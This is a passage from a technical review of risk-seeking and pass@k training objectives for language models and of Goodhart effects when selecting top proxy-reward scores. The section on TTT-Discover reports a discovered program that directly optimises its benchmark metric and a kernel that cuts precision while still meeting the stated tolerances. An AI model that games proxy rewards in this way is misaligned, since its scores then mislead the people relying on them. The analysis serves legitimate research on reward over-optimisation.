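Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 16 answers per question and compared RSPO with the simple estimator at k = 2, 4 and 8. The simple estimator got worse as k rose. RSPO beat it on all five mathematics benchmarks and tended to do best when training and testing used the same k. They recommend drawing at least 2k answers per question, since with n = k there is only one group of k answers to count.

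RSPO's weights are never negative, and Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, regard that as a defect in estimators of this kind. As with positive-only training, every update favours whatever happened to be in the batch. The usual remedy of subtracting the average weight of the other samples introduces a bias here, because sample i is one of the competitors that determine those weights. Their baseline recalculates each of the other weights with sample i left out, so they call it "leave-two-out". The result has a simple form:

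$$A_i = M_{\text{with } i} - M_{\text{without } i}$$

The first term is the average maximum over all groups of k samples in the batch that contain sample i, and the second is the same average over the groups that do not. These weights sum to zero in every batch and keep the gradient unbiased. Takashiro and colleagues also show that two other published estimators point in the same direction as theirs, differing only by a constant factor or a division by the standard deviation.

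The table shows the weights these objectives give to the ten formulas in the earlier batch. The selected fraction is 0.3, and the matching k is 5.7, rounded here to 6. Each column is scaled so that the best formula has a weight of 1.

| Reward | Mean | Top-quantile, ε = 0.3 | Max@6 | Max@6, centred | Exponential, β = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
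| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| 0.40 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.35 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| 0.30 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| 0.20 | −0.43 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| 0.15 | −0.52 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| 0.10 | −0.62 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.22 |

Without centring, max@6 weights samples much like the top-quantile objective, but with a more gradual cutoff. Centring leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the update now makes the third-best formula less likely. The centred max@6 weights and the exponential weights both vary little across the worst formulas, whereas much of the mean objective's update goes towards distinguishing among them.

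In training runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, centring reduced estimated gradient variance by 77.4 per cent compared with Walder and Karkhanis's uncentred estimator. Takashiro and colleagues trained with k = 2 and measured pass@k up to k = 256 on five mathematics benchmarks. At k = 256, their method improved on the uncentred one by 5.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4 per cent for the Llama model. GRPO was still competitive at very small k.

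### Right-or-wrong rewards and hard questions

With rewards of 0 and 1, all these objectives depend only on p, the model's success rate on the question. The gradient for a single question is therefore a multiple of ∇p, the gradient of the mean objective, so the objectives only change how much each question counts relative to the others. None of them can favour a rare correct method over a common one, or a sound proof over a lucky guess.

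*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to compare training methods by the multiplier of ∇p. The table gives this multiplier at four success rates, assuming enough samples to measure p exactly.

| Objective | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, with division by the standard deviation | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
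| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| Top-quantile, ε = 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With pass@8 training, the model nearly stops learning from a question once it solves it half the time. The multiplier shrinks gradually, whereas the top-quantile objective's multiplier drops to zero at p = ε. Nearly stopping there is fine if users always draw eight answers, but it leaves the model unreliable on a single attempt. The exponential objective keeps a useful multiplier even on easy questions, which Jiang and colleagues give as its main advantage over pass@k training.

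The maximum likelihood objective in the last row is the average of log p. Its gradient is an infinite sum of the pass@k gradients over all k, each divided by k. The estimator averages ∇log p(τ|θ) over only the correct answers, instead of dividing by the total number of samples. With N samples, this gives the first N terms of the infinite sum, so drawing more samples changes the objective as well as reducing the noise. The practical version also subtracts the average of ∇log p(τ|θ) over all samples, which gives wrong answers a negative weight. On mathematics, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method used test-time samples up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO.

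### RS-GRPO on mathematics benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues use the name RS-GRPO for GRPO with exponential weights. They tested it with five models on six sets of competition mathematics problems. The table shows pass@1 / pass@32 in per cent, averaged over the six sets, for the three models on which RS-GRPO did best.

| Model and training questions | No training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
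| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath-103K | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath-103K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-12K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-12K | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rises by 1.6 to 5.0 points, and pass@1 stays level or rises by up to 2.6 points. Five of the six benchmarks have 30 or 40 problems each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

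Methods that target pass@k directly can score higher on it than RS-GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepMath-103K, one such method reached 51.0 per cent at pass@32, compared with RS-GRPO's 48.3, but its pass@1 was 26.2 per cent, slightly below GRPO's. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2 as a compromise. With higher values, the model solved more of the training questions at least once, but its average training reward rose more slowly.

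For several models, GRPO fell behind the untrained model once k exceeded 256, as if it had only made familiar solutions more frequent. RS-GRPO stayed ahead of the untrained model on the three models in the table. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat GRPO but still fell behind the untrained model at high k. Jiang and colleagues suspect the best solutions for those two models were too far from where training started.

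A breakdown by problem suggests that the gains came from the harder problems. When RS-GRPO replaced GRPO in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8 per cent of problems went from no correct answers to a success rate of up to 40 per cent, and 3 per cent fell from that range to none. Among the easiest problems, the changes were a net loss: 3 per cent of all problems lost a perfect success rate and 1 per cent gained one. One would expect this from the multipliers, since RS-GRPO gives less weight to questions that the model already answers well.

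### RiskPO and the lower tail

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) seems to take the opposite approach, emphasising the worst results and ignoring the best. When results are ranked, its objective gives the bottom fifth a weight of 1 + ω, the middle three fifths a weight of 1 and the top fifth a weight of 0, where ω sets the extra emphasis on failures.

RiskPO, however, ranks bundles of five questions rather than answers to the same question. It adds up the model's right-or-wrong scores in each bundle and ranks the bundle by comparing the total with thresholds that it tracks throughout training. A low-ranking bundle is therefore likely to contain hard questions. Bundling also turns a reward of 0 or 1 into a score from 0 to 5. If all the model's answers to a question are wrong, they do not affect the update in GRPO, but they still do in RiskPO because they belong to bundles with different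 totals.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO had an average pass@1 of 46.7 per cent on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for DAPO and 40.4 for GRPO. Entropy collapsed early under GRPO but stayed much higher under RiskPO. Ren and colleagues also trained a risk-seeking version that emphasised the top fifth of bundles instead. It was ahead for the first 50 steps, but then its entropy dropped sharply and its score on the MATH test set rose only from 52 to 54 per cent, while RiskPO's rose from 52 to 56.

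Ren and colleagues conclude that risk-averse objectives are better than risk-seeking ones, but their risk-seeking version differs from RS-GRPO. It emphasises the top-ranked bundles, which consist mostly of questions the model can already answer. RS-GRPO favours the best answers within a question, which with right-or-wrong rewards shifts training towards hard questions, much as RiskPO does. The failure of the risk-seeking bundles is therefore not evidence against max@k or exponential weights.

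The signs of the weights may also matter. RiskPO's formula gives the best-scoring fifth of bundles zero weight and the rest negative weights, which are larger in size for worse scores. Zhu and colleagues also found that training only on wrong answers kept entropy high.

### When variety widens and when it narrows

Several of these methods left the model with more varied answers than GRPO did, even though training on selected samples alone can narrow a generator. A result that Ren and colleagues use in their analysis helps to explain the difference. For a small natural-gradient step of size η, the change in entropy is

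$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p(\tau),\, A(\tau)\big)$$

Entropy falls if the outputs with high weights are already common, and rises if they are rare. Ren and colleagues argue that risk-seeking objectives speed up the collapse in entropy because good answers tend to be the common ones. That is often true on easy questions, but correct answers to a hard question are rare, so favouring them spreads the distribution out, at least until they become common.

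Training on correct answers alone keeps reinforcing them on questions the model has already mastered, whereas pass@k training gives those questions almost no weight. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a saving in opportunity cost, since making answers to a solved question more likely leaves less probability for other approaches. In their runs, which included k = 1, where their estimator is ordinary positive-only training, entropy stayed higher with larger k.

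Methods in this family can still narrow a model's outputs when their weights are all non-negative. Jiang and colleagues report that the uncentred method of Walder and Karkhanis lost entropy quickly, and on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it averaged 16.7 per cent at pass@1 and 36.6 per cent at pass@32, below GRPO on both. They attribute this to the lack of negative weights. Zhang and colleagues see non-negative weights as an advantage, because an answer's log-probability can be pushed down without limit, which can make training unstable. The two findings are compatible, since a larger k can slow the loss of entropy even if centred weights would slow it more.

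Jiang and colleagues also measured variety by counting distinct final answers over 1,024 attempts per problem, and RS-GRPO produced more than GRPO. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, since a competition problem normally has one correct answer and any others are wrong. The higher pass@k is better evidence that some of the variety is useful.

### Training on a single problem

All the methods so far train a model that has to work on new questions. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which uses the model only to find one record-breaking solution, as in symbolic regression. It trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on the problem it is trying to solve and keeps the best solution it finds. A run has 50 steps of 512 attempts each and costs around $500.

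At each step, the method selects eight earlier solutions, and the model generates 64 attempts to improve each one. The selection rule, PUCT, favours solutions that scored well or led to a high-scoring successor, and adds a bonus for rarely tried solutions. The model then learns from each set of 64 results using exponential weights.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no fixed β worked well throughout training. Early on, one lucky attempt can score far above the rest, and a large β lets it dominate the update. Later, the attempts all score nearly the same, and a small β gives them nearly equal weights. The method therefore sets β separately for each group, so that the weights have a KL divergence of log 2 (0.69 nats) from equal weights. Keeping the best half of a group at equal weight would give the same divergence, whereas keeping the best 5 per cent would give 3.0 nats. The exponential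 weights are less even than in the best-half case. For the worked batch of ten formulas, the rule gives the β of 4.4 used in the table, and the best formula has half of the total weight before centring. The rule also makes the method independent of the units of the reward.

TTT-Discover set records on several problems. It lowered the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorics, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a faster GPU kernel, a low-level program for a graphics processor, for an operation used in protein structure prediction. The ablations also used the kernel task, with the same number of attempts in each run.

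| Training objective | Starting point of each attempt | Best runtime, μs |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Earlier solution, chosen by PUCT | 1203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | Earlier solution, chosen by PUCT | 1484 |
| Mean | Earlier solution, chosen by PUCT | 1986 |
| No training | Earlier solution, chosen by PUCT | 2061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | Earlier solution, chosen by a simpler rule | 1329 |
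| Exponential, adaptive β | From scratch | 5274 |
| Mean | From scratch | 5329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5352 |

The best human kernel took 1371 μs. When attempts built on earlier solutions, training on the mean objective reduced the runtime by only 75 μs compared with no training, while adaptive exponential weights reduced it by 858 μs. When every attempt started from scratch, the objective made almost no difference. As in the symbolic regression experiments with genetic programming, the objective could reinforce good candidates only after something else had produced them.

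Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning, such as a schedule for β designed for this task, could have improved the alternatives. The table also gives the best kernel from each run on one task, so the gaps could change if the runs were repeated. The large effect of reusing solutions is less likely to be due to chance than the gap between the two selection rules.

### A biological benchmark

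One of the other tasks has a reward that is clearly a proxy. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells by counting RNA molecules, but it misses many of them, so biologists use denoising programs to estimate the true activity. The true values are unknown, so the benchmark splits a dataset's observed molecules into two parts and scores a program on how well its denoised version of one part predicts the other.

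TTT-Discover started from an established program called MAGIC and trained on data from the pancreas. Its reward was the mean squared error, with a constraint on a second statistical measure. On two held-out datasets, the benchmark score rose from 0.64 to 0.71 and 0.73, respectively. The new program includes steps that "directly optimize the benchmark metric".

Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, found the change simple and consistent with MAGIC's approach. But he warned that better scores on such metrics may not lead to new biological insights, and called for tests on biologically relevant tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a similar disclaimer. The held-out datasets show that the program did not merely fit the pancreas data, but they can't show whether the metric is a good guide, because they are scored with the same metric.

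The kernel task raised a milder concern of the same kind. The competition's organisers noted that the winning kernel stores intermediate values at 16-bit precision. This met the stated tolerances but could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

### Diversity collapse in the follow-ups

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, found that TTT-Discover's solutions become less varied during training. They sorted correct solutions by the type of algorithm used and measured the entropy over these types on four mathematical tasks. By the fifth epoch, the entropy had fallen to an average of 0.65 bits, equivalent to about 1.6 equally common types.

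Their remedy adds a bonus for exploring where the model has learned little. They train five small sets of additional weights, called adapters, on the same frozen model. They treat disagreement between the adapters about the next token as a sign that the model has not yet learned enough, and give the attempt a higher weight. The bonus grows with β, so it is strongest when rewards have become nearly equal. Because adapters trained on the same data soon become alike, a further term in the objective keeps them different. In early tests without this term, the disagreement disappeared within two or three epochs.

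With the bonus, the average entropy was about 1.42 bits, equivalent to 2.7 equally common types, and the best reward was higher on three of the four tasks. Riaz and colleagues attribute the original collapse to maximising expected reward, but TTT-Discover maximises the exponential objective, which is risk-seeking. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 attempts per epoch, whereas the original TTT-Discover work used 120 billion parameters and 512 attempts per step. A smaller search may lose variety sooner.

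In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) keep the exponential objective but use it to train only a small model, which proposes changes in plain language. A larger frozen model writes the program. Training can therefore narrow the range of ideas proposed but can't damage the larger model's ability to write working code. This system, Guidance-TTT, reached 1129 μs on the kernel task and 91.89 points on a shape-packing task, where the best human score was 89.10 and TTT-Discover scored 83.72. Much of the packing gain seems to come from the larger model, GLM-5.2. When the older gpt-oss-120b wrote the programs instead, Guidance-TTT scored 83.19, about the same as TTT-Discover, at 58 per cent lower cost.

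## Selecting the top scores of an imperfect reward

An output can reach the top of a batch because it is good or because the scoring function overrates it. To separate the two, write the proxy reward as

$$U = V + X$$

where V is the output's true value and X is the error in its score. One round of selection keeps the fraction ε of outputs with the highest U. How much this helps depends on the average V of the outputs it keeps.

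### Independent Gaussian error

Suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X is an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The expected true value of an output that scores U is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\,|\,U] = \frac{U}{1+s^2}$$

The variance of the scores is 1 + s², and the true value contributes 1 of it, so on average a share 1/(1+s²) of any score comes from the true value. The expected true value is proportional to the score, so this share is the same for every selected fraction and for any weighting of the selected samples, including the weights R − q.

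The top 5 per cent of a normal distribution average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected outputs have an average proxy reward of 2.06√(1+s²) and an average true value of 2.06/√(1+s²). The table gives both averages for three selected fractions.

| Error s | Real share | Top 50%, proxy / true | Top 5%, proxy / true | Top 0.1%, proxy / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 / 0.80 | 2.06 / 2.06 | 3.37 / 3.37 |
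| 1 | 50% | 1.13 / 0.56 | 2.92 / 1.46 | 4.76 / 2.38 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.52 / 0.25 | 6.52 / 0.65 | 10.65 / 1.06 |

A larger error raises the selected outputs' scores but lowers their true values, so a high average score is not evidence that selection worked well. The true value still rises from left to right in every row, so with this kind of error, tighter selection is wasteful but never harmful.

### Light and heavy tails

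This favourable result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The density of a Gaussian error of size x is proportional to exp(−x²/2s²), so each extra unit of error reduces the density by a larger factor than the last. The most probable combination that gives a very high score t includes both error and true value, with V = t/(1+s²).

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³. Doubling x then makes such an error only eight times rarer, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. With errors like these, a very high score most probably comes from an extreme error on an ordinary output.

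Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a theorem for each case, assuming that X and V are independent and that selection keeps every output above a threshold t:

- **Light tails.** If the probability that the error exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, goes to zero as t rises, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit.
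- **Heavy tails.** If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the tail of V is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t, then the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the average over all outputs.

In the second outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", extreme selection is no better than choosing at random, although milder selection may have helped.

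Tighter selection can raise the average true value and then lower it. Suppose the score is exact for 999 outputs in 1,000, and a bug adds 10 to the score of the other one. The top 5 per cent have an average true value of 2.03, and the top 1 per cent have 2.43. But the top 0.1 per cent are nearly all bugged outputs, and their average true value is about zero. Even tighter selection would pick the best of the bugged outputs, so the true value would rise again. With a heavy-tailed error it would not recover, because tighter selection would keep finding larger errors.

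The top-quantile gradient is more sensitive to such errors than selection alone, because it gives more weight to samples that score further above the threshold. A batch of 1,000 contains one bugged output on average. At ε = 0.05, that output is one of 50 selected samples but gets about 29 per cent of the total weight. With the rank-based weights described earlier, it would get about 4 per cent.

Many true objectives have a maximum. An answer, for example, can be no better than correct. For these objectives, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Whether or Where?* that the effect of selecting ever-higher scores depends on the error in the reward. If the error is Gaussian, the average true value of the selected samples approaches the maximum. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average returns to that of the original samples. Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, lies between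 these cases, and the average levels off. If 20 per cent of answers are correct and the Laplace error has a scale of 1, about 40 per cent of the highest-scoring answers are correct, however tight the selection.

Heavy-tailed errors can also go unnoticed until n is large. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n for up to 512 samples with heavy-tailed errors drawn from Student t distributions. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value rose and then fell. With 30, it was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually fall. They also prove that if true values change only for outputs in the top fraction δ of scores, the result of best-of-n changes by at most nδ times the range of true values. A trial with a few hundred samples therefore reveals almost nothing about errors that affect one output in a million.

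### Correlation among the top scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether the proxy and the true value are still correlated within the selected fraction. This matters for the top-quantile gradient, which gives the most weight to the highest of the selected scores. If the correlation is negative, the outputs with the most weight tend to have the lowest true value of those selected.

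For independent error, the answer again depends on the tails. When both quantities are Gaussian, the correlation shrinks towards zero as selection tightens, but so slowly that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero. It turns negative if the error follows a power law, with density proportional to x^(−β) and β above 3. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, those with true value g then have an average score of

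$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

which falls as g rises. With β = 4 and m = 10, worthless outputs above the threshold average 15 and perfect ones average 14.5. A worthless output needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and with a power law, larger errors also overshoot it by more. The correlation can be as low as about −0.5.

If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When the true value has the thicker tail, its correlation with the proxy among the top scores approaches 1, so extreme selection works very well. The correlation becomes negative when the error has a sufficiently thicker tail.

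El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case with a bounded true value to derive the rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and true value. A correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 5 per cent would require about 0.9988. The rule is far too strict for other cases. In the Gaussian example with s = 1, the correlation is only 0.71 and selecting the top 0.1 per cent still helps. In one of their examples with two power laws, problems start only when the selected fraction is down to about one output in four million.

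### Why a KL penalty may not help

When developers train language models on human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so training maximises E[U] − β·KL. They hope that a model close to the original can't exploit errors in the reward much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails for heavy-tailed rewards. For any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit.

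The proof uses a modified model in which a tiny fraction of outputs score extremely high. Suppose the original model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³, so the probability of a reward above 10,000 is one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.02 nats. Using a threshold of one million and a probability of one in 100,000 gives the same increase with 0.0003 nats. Nearly all outputs are the same as before, so if the extreme scores are errors, the true value hardly changes. With a standard normal reward, raising the average by 15 would require at least 112 nats.

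For light-tailed rewards, limiting the KL divergence limits the average reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

The negative theorem proves that bad generators exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case the true value could still improve. They also point out that a bounded reward avoids the problem. The symbolic regression reward 1/(1 + NRMSE) cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply to it. However, squeezing a heavy-tailed score into a fixed range leaves the outputs in the same order, so a round of selection still keeps the same ones.

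Selection has a different safeguard, because keeping exactly the top 5 per cent always moves the distribution by 3.0 nats and cannot make one rare output arbitrarily common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the average proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ) if large rewards are at least as rare as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. But the bound only limits how far the proxy can rise, and the theorem on heavy-tailed error still implies that the whole gain can come from error in the proxy.

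### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores of two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. The scores were roughly normally distributed for Starling on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model and for the smaller model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

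Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found was too improbable and scored too low to exploit. A generator that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

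Light tails in the reward suggest light tails in the error. If the error were also independent of the true value, over-optimisation should not occur, but Gao and colleagues had observed it with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value depend on each other. For instance, the features that a reward model scores too highly may make an output worse.

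### When error depends on true value

The Gaussian calculation extends easily to dependent errors. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that for high thresholds the real share of the score becomes

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. A negative covariance then increases the share, because high true values tend to come with negative errors, so a high score requires enough true value to make up for the error.

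If the error varies more than the true value, the share of the gain in proxy reward that is true value can be negative. With s = 3 and a correlation of −0.5 between error and true value, it is −7 per cent. The top 5 per cent of outputs then have an average proxy reward of 5.46 and an average true value of −0.39, compared with +0.65 when the error is independent. The selected outputs are worse on average than randomly chosen ones, even though every distribution is Gaussian.

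Removing the correlation isn't enough to fix this. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every true value. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 get Gaussian error with variance 4, and all others get an exact score. The highest scores then nearly all belong to outputs in the middle band, because a very large error is more likely than an equally high true value. The average true value of these top-scoring outputs should approach 1, rather than 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because better outputs within the band still have an advantage. With either limit, the average true value eventually stops improving as selection gets stricter.

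El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every true value but a thicker tail at lower true values. As selection tightens, the average true value of the selected outputs falls towards minus infinity. But a thinner tail can be more damaging. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly when the true value is close to its minimum of zero, and the true value of the selected outputs falls towards zero faster when the error's tail is thinner.

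*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the same idea to answers that are either correct or wrong. If the scores of both groups are Gaussian, the group with the larger standard deviation makes up most of the very highest scores, even if its mean is lower. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the scores of correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

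| Selected fraction | Share of selected answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Top 30% | 66% |
| Top 5% | 57% |
| Top 1% | 41% |
| Top 0.1% | 17% |

Yano and colleagues estimate n*, the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one, from

$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The estimate is about 7 in this example. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead, it would be about 3,000, so a small difference in spread matters a great deal. The formula is a rough guide to the scale and does not give the best number of samples.

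Gui and colleagues measured how often this happens with real reward models. Their "tail excess" is the average true value of the top-scoring fraction minus the average over all outputs, which is the real gain from one round of selection. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. Selecting the top-scoring eighth lowered the average true value in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on Python programming problems. For three reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave 8 to 17 percentage points fewer correct programs than picking at random. One of the three has 340 billion parameters, and another is a 7-billion-parameter Starling model. Kwa and colleagues had found no sign of heavy tails in a Starling model of that size, so light tails are not enough to make selection safe.

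### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The effect of a scoring error also depends on how training uses the score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse the mean objective for a softmax generator with exact gradients. They find that an error usually does no harm if the output is so improbable that it hardly affects the gradient, or if the wrong score is still below the generator's initial average, because training does not favour such an output anyway.

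An error can even help if it gives a low score to a common, mediocre output. In the earlier three-output example, the mean objective at first makes the excellent output C rarer, because probability shifts to the passable output A. If the proxy wrongly gave A a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the log-probability of C would rise at a rate of 0.014 instead of falling at 0.019. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long training time if the best output is rare enough at the start. By the same effect, a middling score for a common bad output is harmful even if the best output still scores highest, because the generator can get stuck on the bad one.

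They tested this on a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct answers let it learn both. This result depended on the model's starting abilities, and in some other cases splitting the reward worked better.

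Shang and colleagues also adapted the usual test of reward models, which measures how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. Their version ignores mistakes among answers that score below the language model's average. It usually predicted training results better than the usual test did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

That analysis does not cover the top-quantile objective, but the objective's weights suggest that more errors would become harmless, since an output scored below the threshold has zero weight however wrong its score is. Errors on rare outputs would become more dangerous, because the objective amplifies rare high-scoring outputs whether or not their scores are correct. If C in the three-output example were actually worthless and its high score were an error, the mean objective would at first make C rarer, whereas the top-quantile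 objective would make it more common from the first step.

### Selecting lucky draws

In some tasks, the same output can get a different score each time, for example because of a random opponent or an inconsistent rater. Selecting the top scores then favours outputs whose scores vary more. Suppose a generator writes A and B equally often, and both have Gaussian scores. A's scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and B's average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The top 5 per cent of scores start at about 0.76. B exceeds this about 10 per cent of the time and A less than 0.1 per cent, so 99 per cent of the selected samples are B, whereas maximising the mean score would favour A.

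Whether this is a mistake depends on what the randomness represents. Petersen and colleagues suggest using the method to pursue a high score in Atari video games, where a score counts even if it came from luck, so B is the right choice. If the randomness is measurement error, choosing B is a mistake, because its best scores would not recur in a second measurement.

Research on return conditioning has studied the same problem. For example, a Decision Transformer learns from recorded games to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward eventually earned in the game. To use it, one gives it a high total as input. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), in a random environment this favours actions whose total rewards have a high upper tail instead of a high average.

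*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice among three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The recorded data contain each action equally often, so a third of the records with a payoff of 1 come from the gamble. An agent that imitates those records gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data does not help, because the selected records leave out the gambles that lost.

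Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such an agent reliably achieves a target only if selecting records by that target leaves the probabilities of the environment's random events unchanged. Their remedy, ESPER, groups records by the agent's behaviour and replaces each record's reward with the average reward of its group. The table compares the best performance of three methods, where 1.0 is the highest possible average. CQL is a standard method that estimates the average value of each action.

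| Task | Conditioning on individual rewards | CQL | Conditioning on group averages (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a puzzle game | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective used for evaluation. When the two agree, the paper finds that imitating successes improves the policy cautiously, and that its main weakness is making too little progress. If the goal is a high average reward, selecting samples above a top-quantile threshold creates the same mismatch when rewards are random.

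### Reward noise on a polynomial

Petersen and colleagues compared the risk-seeking method with priority queue training on formula 4 of the Nguyen benchmarks, a sixth-degree polynomial, adding independent Gaussian noise to every reward. The risk-seeking method's recovery rate stayed stable even at high noise levels, while priority queue training came to depend heavily on exploration and luck as the noise increased.

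This fits their objection that a lucky score can keep its formula in the queue. In a run of 2 million evaluations, about ten have noise more than 4.4 standard deviations above zero, enough to fill a queue of ten. If the noise is large compared with the differences between formulas, even the correct formula would need similar luck to enter the queue. In the risk-seeking method, a lucky score affects only one update.

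The test used a mild kind of noise, because every formula got noise from the same distribution. A formula with true reward r is selected if its noise exceeds q − r, so a better formula is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Equal noise therefore reduces the advantage of better formulas but doesn't reverse it. If both outputs in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.20, A would make up 74 per cent of the selected samples instead of 1 per cent. The noise was also new at each evaluation, so it tended to average out over many batches. An error built into the scoring function is the same each time an output is scored, so training can reinforce it indefinitely.

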